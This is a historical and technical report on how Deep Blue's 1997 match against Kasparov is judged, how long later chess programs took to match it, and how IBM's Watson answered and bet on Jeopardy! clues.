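Many spectators thought that Kasparov was close to winning games 3, 4 and 5. Komodo's analysis supports this only for game 5. It rated the positions in game 3 as roughly equal. In game 4, Nunn had believed that Kasparov missed a win by not advancing a pawn on move 51, but Silver (2014, part 2) reports that Komodo found a rook move that would have held the draw. Deep Blue's log shows that the machine had predicted the pawn advance and planned to answer with the same rook move.

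Kasparov did miss a win in game 5. Deep Blue had been in trouble since move 29, when it offered another unwise queen exchange. In the third part, Silver (2015) found that a rook check on move 44 led to a winning position in every line he examined with Komodo. Kasparov moved his knight instead, and Deep Blue forced a draw.

In game 6, Kasparov played an opening he rarely used and advanced a pawn too early on his seventh move. Deep Blue replied with a well-known knight sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, less than an hour into the game. Schaeffer and Plaat think he accidentally reversed the order of two moves. Kasparov's later explanation was that he had not expected a computer to sacrifice a knight without an immediate gain. In either case, the opening decided the game, so the game is very weak evidence of how far Deep Blue's search or evaluation was ahead of other programs.

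Schaeffer and Plaat judged that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. Silver found few serious mistakes by Deep Blue, but he also thought Kasparov was the stronger player overall. The games put Deep Blue near the champion's level but did not show that it was better.

According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Kasparov refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much stronger than commercial software. He followed the conventional advice for playing against computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for the computer to make positional mistakes. He later wrote that this worked perfectly in the first game and never again in the match.

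### How much six games prove

Hsu estimated that Deep Blue played at a rating of about 2875 in the match. Kasparov was rated about 2815, and adding the 58 points implied by the match score gives 2873. Hsu said nobody should take this figure too seriously because the sample was so small.

In a simple model, each game consists of two half points, and a player wins each half point with a probability equal to their expected score. Two equal players would draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did, and each would win about 39 percent of six-game matches by scoring 3.5 or more. A player 100 Elo points weaker than their opponent would still win about 10 percent. Deep Blue could therefore have won the match even if it was well below Kasparov's level.

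The improvement since 1996 is equally uncertain. Deep Blue's performance against Kasparov rose from 120 rating points below him to 58 above him, a gain of 178 in 15 months, but that gain reflects a match score only 1.5 points higher. The team's own tests and the logs are better evidence that the machine had improved.

Deep Blue also played all six games against Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out that IBM had paid for the right to play him rather than earning it in qualifying matches against other leading players. They thought an opponent with a different style, such as the former champion Anatoly Karpov, might have given Deep Blue more trouble.

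### Secrecy and suspected human help

Kasparov complained about the conditions of the match. IBM was his opponent, the sponsor and the organizer, and Schaeffer and Plaat note that it paid all the supposedly impartial people involved. They do not doubt the officials' honesty, and they point out that the arrangement did not bother Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he had accepted the conditions and that the loss was his own fault.

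Kasparov had a stronger complaint about preparation. IBM's team could study his published games, but he had none of the new machine's games to study because IBM had prepared it in secret. When he challenged IBM to a rematch, he asked to see the logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance. IBM turned down the rematch and retired the machine. Because of the imbalance in preparation, the score may overstate how well Deep Blue would have done against an opponent with time to learn its weaknesses, as Kasparov had in 1996.

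The most serious accusation came after game 3, when Kasparov suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue in game 2. He could not understand how a machine could find the bishop move, which he thought only the world's top players could find, and then miss what he considered an easy draw. Murray Campbell was furious. Schaeffer and Plaat replied that Kasparov had missed the draw too.

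They also explained how the program could have found the move. Deep Blue's top choice at first was to win material with its queen, but the score of that move fell as it searched deeper. It searched for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three, which fits its rule of spending more time when its best move began to look worse. It then chose the bishop move, which kept its gains and gave Kasparov less in return. All of this was within its search depth, but the perpetual check was too far ahead.

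During the match, Kasparov demanded printouts of the machine's calculations, and IBM refused. In *Mind over Machine*, Hoekenga (2007) reports Benjamin's defense that nobody would expect a human player to reveal his analysis in the middle of a match. Hoekenga writes that IBM handed over the printouts the day after the match, but in an article dated 26 May, Kasparov said he had still not received the complete set. Both statements could be true if IBM first gave him only part of the records.

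The published logs contain no sign of human help. In comments under Silver's 2015 article, a poster using Benjamin's name said that the logs show Deep Blue preferring each move just before playing it. He also denied that anyone had changed the program during a game, although the rules allowed changes between games. Skeptics there objected that IBM had produced the logs itself and could have altered them. Testing the position on modern programs cannot settle that objection, because if they choose the same move, that shows only that a computer can find it. Rerunning the position publicly on the original machine would have been a better test. Still, no positive evidence supports the accusation, and the program's known search rules can explain both the bishop move and the blunder eight moves later.

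## How long did others take to match Deep Blue?

No other program beat a reigning world champion in a match until December 2006, nine years and seven months after Deep Blue did. The lag was shorter by easier criteria. Deep Fritz, a commercial program, drew a match with a champion in 2002, and in 2004 a version of Fritz running on a laptop scored highly against leading grandmasters.

| Matching criterion | Met by | Date | Lag |
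|---|---|---|---|
| Even score in a tournament of leading grandmasters | Deep Junior, 4.5 out of 9 at Dortmund | July 2000 | 3 years 2 months |
| Drawn match with a reigning champion | Deep Fritz, 4–4 against Kramnik | October 2002 | 5 years 5 months |
| Drawn match with the top-rated player | Deep Junior, 3–3 against Kasparov | January 2003 | 5 years 8 months |
| The same, over four games | X3D Fritz, 2–2 against Kasparov | November 2003 | 6 years 6 months |
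| Winning score against leading grandmasters on a laptop | Fritz 8, 3.5 out of 4 at Bilbao | October 2004 | 7 years 5 months |
| One-sided match win over a top-ten player | Hydra, 5.5–0.5 against Adams | June 2005 | 8 years 1 month |
| Rating above Deep Blue's estimated 2875 on an ordinary PC | Rybka 1.2, 2902 on the Swedish list | 2006 | about 9 years |
| Match win over a reigning champion | Deep Fritz, 4–2 against Kramnik | December 2006 | 9 years 7 months |

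Deep Blue never played any of these programs, because IBM had retired it. We can compare them only by their results against humans, rating lists and later analysis of their moves. A match needs a sponsor and a willing champion, so a program could be strong enough for years before it played one. The match dates may therefore overstate how long rivals took to catch up.

### Three drawn matches

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, played an eight-game match against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. Deep Fritz was a multiprocessor version of Fritz, the program that had beaten IBM's prototype in 1995, and it ran on a commercially available machine with eight processors. According to a post in the forum thread *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002*, it searched 3.5 million positions a second, about a thirty-sixth of Deep Blue's average in 1997.

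The rules helped Kramnik far more than IBM's had helped Kasparov. The programmers had to stop changing Fritz some time before the match, and Kramnik practiced against a copy for several months. If a game went past 56 moves, he could adjourn it overnight and analyze the position with his copy. He won games 2 and 3 by playing quietly for long-term advantages that the program's search could not reach. He lost game 5 through a severe blunder. In game 6 he sacrificed a piece for an attack that failed, and resigned in a position he could probably have drawn, much as Kasparov had in 1997.

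The match ended 4–4. Deep Blue never faced an opponent who had practiced against it, so a draw under these rules may be as good a result as Deep Blue's win. But Fritz was not clearly the best program available. It qualified by narrowly beating a rival, Junior, after losing the first five of their 24 games, and the reigning computer champion, Shredder, did not take part.

Kasparov was no longer champion in January 2003, but he still had the highest rating in the world. He drew a six-game match at classical time controls with Deep Junior, which searched three million positions a second. Each side won one game. In the last game Kasparov had a decent position but offered a draw because, he said, he feared blundering. That November he drew a four-game match with X3D Fritz, again with one win each, wearing 3D glasses to see a virtual board.

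Four games under such odd conditions are weak evidence by themselves, but across all three matches the programs scored 9 points out of 18 against the two strongest opponents available.

### Hydra's win over Michael Adams

Hydra was the closest successor to Deep Blue in design, since it combined custom chess hardware with a cluster of computers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005), the cluster was in Abu Dhabi and had 64 machines, each with a 3.06 GHz Intel Xeon processor. In June 2005, Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, 5.5 to 0.5 in a six-game match in London.

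Hydra's 5.5 points against Adams are much stronger evidence than Deep Blue's 3.5 against Kasparov. If each game is modelled as two coin flips worth half a point each, an equal player would score 5.5 or more in only 0.3 percent of six-game matches, but 3.5 or more in 39 percent. Hydra was almost certainly well above Adams's level. Some critics said Adams had prepared less carefully than Kramnik and Kasparov. He was also not the champion, so Hydra did not meet the strictest criterion.

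Hydra had a much smaller lead over PC programs than Deep Blue had in 1997. It beat Shredder 5.5 to 2.5 in an eight-game match in 2004, according to the game results in *Beyond Deep Blue* (Newborn, 2011). That score corresponds to a lead of about 137 rating points, or 69 percent, whereas IBM's chess chips had scored 95 percent against commercial programs. In October 2004, Hydra and Fritz 8 played in a team event in Bilbao against the grandmasters Veselin Topalov, Ruslan Ponomariov and Sergey Karjakin. Each program scored 3.5 out of 4, although Fritz was running on a laptop with a 1.7 GHz processor. These results show that a program no longer needed special hardware to beat players at this level, though four games are too few to show that Fritz was Hydra's equal.

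### Deep Fritz's win over Kramnik

Kramnik was the undisputed champion when he played Deep Fritz again, in Bonn, from 25 November to 5 December 2006. This time the program ran on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and examined about 8 million positions a second. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz 2006*, Kramnik received $500,000 for playing and would have received $1 million if he had won.

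He again had an advance copy of the program from mid-October, although the final version had an updated opening book. While Fritz was playing from that book, he could see its moves and statistics on a screen. The rules also limited Fritz to five-piece endgame tables, when complete six-piece tables already existed.

Fritz won 4 to 2, with two wins and four draws. Kramnik missed winning chances in games 1 and 5. In game 2, he overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move in an even position. He needed a win in game 6 to level the match, so he chose a sharper opening, and lost. If he had drawn game 2, the final score would have been 3.5 to 2.5, the same as Deep Blue's. An equal player would win by 4 to 2 or more in about 19 percent of six-game matches, so the score is only modest evidence that Fritz was stronger. The result still meets the criterion of a match win over the champion, under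 rules that gave Kramnik more help than Kasparov had.

Fritz was probably not the strongest program in the world. When ChessBase, which sold Fritz, described it as the leading program, the chess programmer Tord Romstad objected angrily. *Rybka's immortal game* reports that Jeroen Noomen ran about 650 test games between Fritz 10 and Rybka 2.2, a newer program, and that Rybka scored 65 percent, a lead of about 108 rating points. Noomen prepared Rybka's openings, so he was not a neutral tester, but the sample was large. So more than one team could probably have beaten the champion by late 2006.

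Ponomariov beat Fritz in November 2005, the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

### Rating the programs by their moves

The matches had different human opponents, and some of those humans played badly. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, tried to avoid this problem by judging the moves themselves. For Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a later program, Rybka 3, analyzed the games, and a statistical model converted the accuracy of each player's moves into a rating. He had calibrated the model on thousands of games by humans of known strength. It gives these results:

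| Program | Opponent | Year | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Kasparov | 1997 | 2850 ± 190 |
| Deep Junior | Dortmund field | 2000 | 2845 ± 165 |
| Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 2002 | 3055 ± 140 |
| Deep Junior | Kasparov | 2003 | 2855 ± 275 |
| X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 2003 | 2955 ± 175 |
| Hydra | Adams | 2005 | 3160 ± 115 |
| Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 2006 | 2985 ± 160 |

The margins are two standard deviations, and they are wide because a match has only a few hundred moves to analyze. Hydra's estimate is 310 points above Deep Blue's, with a margin of about 220 if the errors are independent, so Hydra was very likely the better player. The other differences from Deep Blue are all within their margins of error.

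On this evidence, a program may have equaled Deep Blue as early as 2000. At Dortmund that year, Deep Junior scored 4.5 out of 9, drawing with Anand and Adams and losing to Kramnik. Regan warns that his method really measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka's, and that it becomes less reliable for ratings above about 3000. It also doesn't measure how well a program sets its opponent difficult problems. The estimates are still useful because they compare Deep Blue with its successors on one scale.

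### The Swedish rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware at tournament time controls and publishes their ratings. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a list that covers 397 computers dating back to 1984 and is based on 155,019 games, far more than any match against a human.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the history and future of AI progress, used the list in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) to date when programs passed the best humans. It chose 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above Kasparov's human record of 2851. The list's test machine at the time was an ordinary PC with a 1.2 GHz processor. Rybka's rating is also above the 2875 that Hsu estimated for Deep Blue, but this comparison is loose because Rybka's rating came from games against other programs.

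A separate AI Impacts study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, looked for sudden jumps in the list. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. It compared the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth ten years or more. The most notable one, in 2008, was worth four years. The association had introduced a faster test machine and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time, and both contributed to the jump. AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia and did not verify them.

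We can't tell from this steady trend whether Deep Blue was a jump, because the list covers the programs Deep Blue was ahead of but not Deep Blue itself. The association tested software on standard computers, while Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips and a supercomputer, and IBM never released it for testing.

We can roughly estimate what the list would have shown if it had included Deep Blue. The top rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. At that rate, a lead of 300 to 500 points equals about six to eleven years of progress, which would put Deep Blue near or above the study's ten-year threshold. This assumes that progress was about as fast in the decade before 2006. Part of the lead was also older than Deep Blue, since Hsu's earlier machines had been ahead of most programs for years. The estimate of six to eleven years agrees fairly well with the nine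 and a half years that passed before another program beat a champion.

### How later programs searched deeper with less computing

In 2006, Deep Fritz searched deeper than Deep Blue had, though it examined only about a sixteenth as many positions a second. ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* describes a photograph of Deep Fritz's screen during the second game in Bonn, when it had reached a depth of 18 plies in 28 seconds at 9.46 million positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 plies in three minutes.

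The difference comes from the effective branching factor, the number by which each extra ply multiplies the work. Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions to reach 12.2 plies, which implies a factor of about 7, while Fritz searched about 265 million to reach 18 plies, which implies a factor of about 3. Small differences in this factor have a large effect in a deep search. About 2.2 billion positions are enough for 12 plies at a factor of 6, but for nearly 20 plies at a factor of 3.

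A chess position usually has 30 to 40 legal moves. According to Regan, alpha-beta pruning with good move ordering reduces the effective number to about 6. He credits much of the later progress in software to null-move pruning and late-move reductions, which narrow the search further at a small risk of error.

Null-move pruning works because making a move is almost always better than passing. Suppose Black has just lost a queen in one line of the search, White is to move, and six plies remain. The program needs to confirm that Black should avoid this line. If each ply multiplies the number of positions by 6, a normal search takes 6⁶ = 46,656 positions. The program first lets White pass and searches Black's replies to a reduced depth of, say, three plies, which takes 6³ = 216. If White still stands well enough after giving up a turn, the program abandons the line. Otherwise it runs the full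 search, and the test has added less than half a percent to the work.

The test fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing because every legal move worsens their position. These positions mostly occur in endgames, where a program can recognize the danger and switch the test off. Deep Blue did not use the test.

Late-move reductions save work on moves that look unpromising. The program ranks the moves using the results of its previous round, searches the first few to full depth and searches the rest less deeply. Suppose there are 36 moves and a full search of each needs four more plies. The total is 36 × 6⁴ = 46,656 positions. If the program searches four moves fully and the other 32 to only two plies, the total is

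4 × 1,296 + 32 × 36 = 6,336

which saves 86 percent. If one of the shallow searches gives a surprisingly good score, the program can search that move again to full depth for another 1,296 positions. Programs repeat the reductions throughout the tree, so the savings multiply, and Regan writes that they can bring the effective factor below 2. The danger is that a strong move may look weak at first. A reduced search can miss a forced checkmate until the program is looking about twice as deep.

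An 18-ply search with these shortcuts is therefore not six plies better than Deep Blue's full-width search to 12 plies. The position on Fritz's screen also had fewer pieces than most, and the program could reuse results it had stored on earlier moves. Even so, Fritz's programmers were getting much more out of each position searched than Deep Blue's had.

Ordinary processors also became better suited to chess. A 64-bit processor can work with one bit for every square of the board at once, so a program can store the locations of all the white pawns, for example, in a single number and test or update them together. Deep Blue's chip had done something similar with a grid of 64 circuits. Regan writes that the 64-bit technique reduced the advantage of special hardware.

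Commercial programmers also had the advantage of more testing. Newborn points out that thousands of users reported problems in programs such as Fritz, while Deep Blue had played relatively few games before it met Kasparov.

### How much came from hardware and how much from software

The best way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run a later program on an older computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes such an experiment with Stockfish 8, a strong open-source program. The experimenter limited how many positions Stockfish could search, had it play about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs, and used published benchmarks to convert the limits into the speeds of real computers.

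At full speed on modern hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, when it was slowed to the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994. A follow-up post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives it a rating of about 3000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common processor in 1997. With this software, an ordinary PC could have beaten Kasparov in 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to do it.

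If the best PC programs of 1997 were 300 to 500 points weaker than Deep Blue, their ratings were between about 2375 and 2575. Later software then added 425 to 625 points on the same computer, and later hardware added another 400. By this rough count, software accounts for between half and three fifths of the total gain. Running an old program on a new computer could give a different split, because newer software may make better use of extra speed.

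The experiment has other limits. The experimenter thought the estimates of computing power could be off by 20 percent or somewhat more, and the matching dates by up to two years. Stockfish also had a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486, as the experimenter conceded in comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*. Nobody could have written Stockfish 8 in 1994, because programmers set the weights in modern evaluation functions by playing huge numbers of test games, which requires fast computers. Some of the gain credited to software therefore depended on better hardware.

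Stockfish 8 also includes many years of work done after Deep Fritz beat Kramnik. For the period up to 2006, we can only estimate hardware's share of the improvement from search speeds. The slowed chip in Hsu's 1997 tests searched roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second, about as fast as the fastest PC program. Deep Fritz was 23 to 57 times faster in 2006, or about four and a half to six doublings.

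Newborn assumes that each doubling of speed adds about 100 rating points. The Stockfish experiment implies only about 52, averaged over a much wider range of speeds. At those rates, the faster search was worth between 235 and 580 points, against a gap of 300 to 500 or more, so speed may have closed about half of the gap or nearly all of it. This estimate also counts any gains from faster code as gains from hardware. Programs also counted positions differently and varied widely in speed. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (1997) gives only 15,000 to 20,000 positions a second for Chessmaster 5000, a leading program of the time.

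### Hsu's forecast of a champion on a desktop

In 1999, Hsu suggested a quicker way to catch up, using a redesigned chess chip that would search about 30 million positions a second. He wrote that it might make it possible to beat the world champion with a desktop PC or even a laptop. In his slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, he added that if one chip was not enough, a small array of them in a PC could be. This is plausible, because four or five of these chips would have equaled the 126 million positions a second that Deep Blue averaged against Kasparov, and a few chips would have wasted less of their capacity than Deep Blue's 480 did.

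Nobody built the machine, although Hsu tried to after leaving IBM. He was right that a PC would be able to beat a champion, but one did so only years later, with ordinary processors. The long lag was therefore partly due to a lack of effort. A sponsor willing to pay for Hsu's chip and a match could perhaps have shortened it by several years.

By 2008 a handheld computer was enough to match Deep Blue. Pocket Fritz 3, running on a 624 MHz processor, won the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires with six wins and four draws, and a performance rating of 2690. The next year a new version won the tournament on a mobile phone, with 9.5 points out of 10. The opponents were far weaker than Kasparov, but Regan rated the program's moves at 2905, with a margin of error of 165 points, which put it level with Deep Blue within that margin. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had searched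 more than 6,000 times as many.

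## How did Watson answer Jeopardy! clues?

Watson's software, which IBM called DeepQA, answered a clue by producing hundreds of possible answers, collecting evidence about each one, and calculating how likely each was to be right. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the probability for its best answer was high enough. Possible quiz answers can't be listed from rules the way legal chess moves can, so Watson had to find them in stored text before it could compare them.

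Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the comparison with the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." The answer is Argentina, but a simple text search ranks Bolivia higher because the news often reported on its border dispute with Chile. The paper describes only the last stages for this clue, but its general account of DeepQA is detailed enough to reconstruct the earlier ones.

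### The answer type

Watson started by parsing the clue, or working out its grammar. It then looked for the focus, the part that the answer can replace to make a complete statement. In the Chile clue, the focus is "this country", and replacing it gives "Chile shares its longest land border with Argentina", a statement that Watson could check against its sources. Watson also looked for the lexical answer type, the word that names the kind of thing the answer is, in this case "country".

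The team found 2,500 different answer types in a random sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most frequent types covered less than half of the clues. About 12 percent of clues named no type, or referred to the answer only with a word such as "it" or "this". That leaves at least 38 percent of the clues for the other 2,300 types, or roughly three or four clues per type. A full game has 61 clues, so the sample equals about 330 games, and a typical rare type would come up once in 80 to 100 games.

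Given these numbers, IBM could not use hand-built databases as Watson's main source of answers. It could have paid people to compile tables of countries, films and presidents, but the tables would have helped only with the common types and left more than half of the clues unsolved. The team also wanted methods that IBM could reuse elsewhere.

In 2010, Watson could look up the answer directly in existing databases for fewer than 2 percent of clues. To do so, it had to recognize a relation in the clue that a database also recorded, such as "borders" in the Chile clue. The relations varied so much that recognizing all the most frequent ones would have helped with about 25 percent of clues at best.

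### Compound clues and puzzles

Some clues combine facts that seldom appear together in one document. One clue describes an archaic word for a mischievous child that can also mean a rogue. Watson could split this clue in two, run the whole system on each half, and look for an answer that fitted both, in this case "rapscallion".

Other clues contain one question inside another. One such clue was to name the country farthest north among the four that have no diplomatic relations with the United States. Watson could first find the four countries, which the paper lists as Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and then find which is farthest north. It did not have to decide in advance whether to split a clue, because it could try several interpretations and keep the answer with the best evidence. The Chile clue needs no splitting because it requires only a single fact.

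*Jeopardy!* also has puzzle categories with their own rules. In "Rhyme Time", for example, the answer to a clue about where Pelé stores his ball is "soccer locker". Puzzles make up only 2 to 3 percent of clues, but they usually fill a whole category of five, and a contestant who gets all five wrong will often lose the game. Other unusual clues contain puns or ask for a missing word in a song title. According to *Special Questions and techniques* (Prager et al., 2012), these went through the normal DeepQA process, but some kinds had their own programs for finding or scoring answers.

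### The stored text

The team collected Watson's sources before the match, starting with encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles and literary works. A program then expanded this collection by searching the web for pages related to each document, cutting the pages into short passages that made sense on their own, and keeping the passages that added the most information about the document's subject.

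The finished collection had 6.8 million documents and took up 50 gigabytes, according to *Making Watson fast* (Epstein, Schor and colleagues, 2012). Watson also used WordNet, which records how English words are related, and public databases such as DBpedia. The team built another database with a program that extracted facts from text. For example, the program found that texts often call Aachen a city or a town but less often a junction (Murdock and Tesauro, *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*). Watson could use counts of these descriptions to judge whether a candidate answer was the right type.

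Because the text did not change during a game, the team could also analyze its grammar in advance. The analysis could take days on hundreds of processors. The results were about five times as large as the text, which brought the total to about 300 gigabytes.

### Search and candidate answers

Watson turned each clue into several queries and sent them to more than one search engine. A standard ranking method scores a document higher the more often it contains a query word, but gives less weight to words that are common throughout the collection. In the Chile clue, "Chile" and "border" therefore count for much more than "with" or "this".

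Watson then extracted candidate answers from the results. The title of an encyclopedia article could be a candidate, and so could the names of people and places in a passage. For a few types of answer, such as countries and US presidents, Watson could take candidates from a fixed list. The candidates for the Chile clue included Argentina and Bolivia.

Watson could give the right answer only if this stage found it, so the team accepted hundreds of wrong candidates to avoid missing it. In 2010, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions, so even perfect scoring could not have raised Watson's accuracy above that level.

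Scoring every candidate answer in detail would have taken too long, so Watson first ran some quick tests, such as estimating how likely a candidate was to be the right type of answer. About 100 candidates passed and were scored in detail. The rest went straight to the final ranking, with less evidence to support them.

### Scoring the evidence

For each remaining candidate, Watson searched its text again, this time for passages that contained the candidate's name. A search for Argentina with the words of the Chile clue would find passages that mention both countries and their border. More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rated how well the evidence supported each candidate.

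Some of Watson's scorers compared a passage with the clue. Ferrucci and colleagues explain three of these with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving more weight to rare words. Another looked for similar sequences of words, such as the date. Both gave almost the same score to Nixon and Ford, because the two names are in the same sentence. The third scorer compared grammar and could separate them, because "He" in the clue and Nixon in the passage are both the person pardoned.

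Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two best candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. The date scorer ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Geographic scorers used coordinates and known borders, so they could favor Beijing over Sydney when a clue asked for an Asian city.

Several scorers tested whether a candidate had the right answer type. Murdock and Tesauro compared Watson's results with and without them. With the scorers, Watson was more precise at every percentage of questions answered, and the difference was larger when it answered 70 percent of questions than when it answered all of them. The scorers therefore helped Watson estimate how likely its answers were to be correct, as well as choose among candidates.

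For the Chile clue, Bolivia scored well on popularity because of news about the border dispute. But Argentina had much better support from geography, the passages and the reliability of the sources, so Watson ranked it first.

No single scorer dominated the results. The team could add a scorer without rewriting the others, then run the whole system on test questions to see if the new one helped. By 2010 they had run more than 5,500 of these experiments, using about 11 million hours of processor time. A rival who copied the published design would still have had to repeat much of this testing.

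### Merging duplicates

The same answer can appear in several forms, such as "JFK", "Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy". *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) explains why Watson combined the evidence for these forms before it calculated a confidence. If a clue asks for a president from Massachusetts, Watson might find that John F. Kennedy was a president and that Jack Kennedy came from Massachusetts. Each form alone looks like a weak answer, but together they fit the clue. Similarly, Watson could combine "Argentina" with "Argentine Republic" if both were candidates for the Chile clue.

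Merging could also cause errors. If Watson confused "J.F.K." with the airport of that name, it might give the airport as its answer. To reduce this risk, it ranked the separate forms before merging them and normally kept the name of the higher-ranked one. It also merged some answers that were related but not equivalent. In a practice game, Watson had to name what the Lady of the Lake gave King Arthur. It had merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and answered "sword". When the host asked it to be more specific, it replied "Excalibur".

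Watson also had to combine scores when an answer appeared in several passages. Adding them up would favor an answer that appeared in many weak passages. For many scorers, the team used a "decaying sum" instead. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and halves the weight each time:

p₀ + p₁/2 + p₂/4 + …

Suppose one answer has three passages with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, while another has ten passages with scores of 0.2 each. Simple addition gives the first answer 1.8 and the second 2.0, so the second wins. The decaying sum puts the first answer ahead, 1.2 to about 0.4.

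### From scores to a confidence

Watson combined the scores with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. If x₁, x₂ and so on are a candidate's scores, and β₁, β₂ and so on are their weights, then

E = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−E))

where β₀ is a constant. A confidence of 0.8 should mean that about 80 percent of answers with that confidence are correct.

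The scores and weights in this example for the Chile clue are invented. Popularity has a weight of 1, geography and passage support each have a weight of 3, and the constant is −4.

| Candidate | Popularity | Geography | Passage support | E | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Bolivia | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

For Argentina, E is 0.5 + 2.7 + 2.4 − 4 = 1.6. Bolivia is more popular, but Argentina wins because the other two scores have larger weights. The two confidences add up to more than 1 because the model computes each one separately.

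The real system learned its weights from about 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers. Those clues produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each with 550 scores. The team tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but logistic regression consistently worked better. It also needed little manual adjustment, which helped because the team had to retrain the model whenever they changed a scorer.

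The team also added scores that compared each candidate with the others for the same clue. They subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose countries score 1 and other candidates score 0. If 50 of 100 candidates are countries, each country gets an adjusted score of 1. If only one of the 100 is a country, it gets about 10, reflecting that being a country is much stronger evidence in that case.

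Many scorers also had nothing to measure on a given clue. The Chile clue contains no date, for example, so a date scorer can't provide evidence for or against any answer. The team marked these scores as missing, so the model did not treat them as bad scores.

Watson applied its trained models in seven phases, and each phase could use the results of the one before:

| Phase | What Watson did |
|---|---|
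| Hitlist normalization | Ranked all the candidates and kept the best 100 |
| Base | Ranked them again, with separate models for dates, numbers, puzzles and other broad kinds of clue |
| Transfer learning | Adjusted the ranking for rarer kinds of clue, such as Final Jeopardy |
| Answer merging | Combined different forms of the same answer |
| Elite | Ranked the best five again |
| Evidence diffusion | Shared evidence between related answers |
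| Multi-answers | Joined answers when a clue asked for more than one |

The elite phase was useful because the scores that separate good candidates from bad ones may not separate the best candidates from one another. Evidence diffusion helped with clues such as one asking which country a traveler reaches by flying into Sunan International Airport. Most texts connect the airport with Pyongyang, a city, but Watson could transfer some of that evidence to North Korea because Pyongyang is there and the clue asked for a country.

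Gondek and colleagues compared the full system with a single round of logistic regression. The full system was 4.5 percentage points more accurate, and its precision when Watson answered 70 percent of questions was 5.9 points higher. The team's handling of missing scores accounted for 2.4 points of the gain in accuracy.

### Deciding whether to buzz

A contestant who answers a $1,000 clue with a confidence of 0.83 gains about $660 on average, so Watson should buzz in the example above. If it finds no passages supporting Argentina, E falls to −0.8 and the confidence to 0.31. Argentina is still ahead of Bolivia, but answering would lose $380 on average, so Watson should stay silent even though its best answer is correct.

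The team wanted Watson to answer 70 percent of clues with over 80 percent precision. On the 60 clues of the first two rounds, that means attempting 42 and getting at least 34 right. To reach that target, Watson needed to find many correct answers and also identify which of its answers were probably wrong.

Ferrucci and colleagues' two imaginary systems, each with 40 percent accuracy, show how much money good confidence scores could be worth. Suppose each of 100 clues is worth $1,000 and each system answers the 50 on which it is most confident. The system with perfect confidence scores gets 40 right and 10 wrong and wins $30,000. The system with worthless scores gets about 20 right and 30 wrong and loses about $10,000. Both systems have the same knowledge, so the difference of about $40,000 comes entirely from their confidence scores.

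Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing varied with the state of the game. Suppose only one $800 clue is left before Final Jeopardy, and Watson has $20,000 while its nearest rival has $9,000. If Watson stays silent, the rival can reach at most $9,800, or $19,600 after doubling it in Final Jeopardy, so Watson can guarantee a win by betting nothing. If Watson buzzes and gets the clue wrong, it falls to $19,200, and the rival could overtake it by answering correctly and then doubling its score in Final Jeopardy. Watson should therefore stay silent even if it is 95 percent sure of its answer.

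Near the end of a game, Watson used a statistical model of the contest to estimate the effect of buzzing. It simulated the rest of the game many times and compared how often it won after buzzing with how often it won after staying silent.

### Finding Daily Doubles and placing bets

Watson's strategy software was separate from DeepQA. When it was Watson's turn to choose a clue, the software could look for the Daily Doubles. It started with how often Daily Doubles had appeared in each position on the board in past games, and updated the probabilities as clues were played. Finding one also kept the opponents from getting it.

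Players bet on Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy before they see the clue, so Watson had to estimate its chance of being right before it could calculate its confidence in an answer. It also had to account for its opponents' scores. For Final Jeopardy, it had time to run simulations and choose the bet that won most often.

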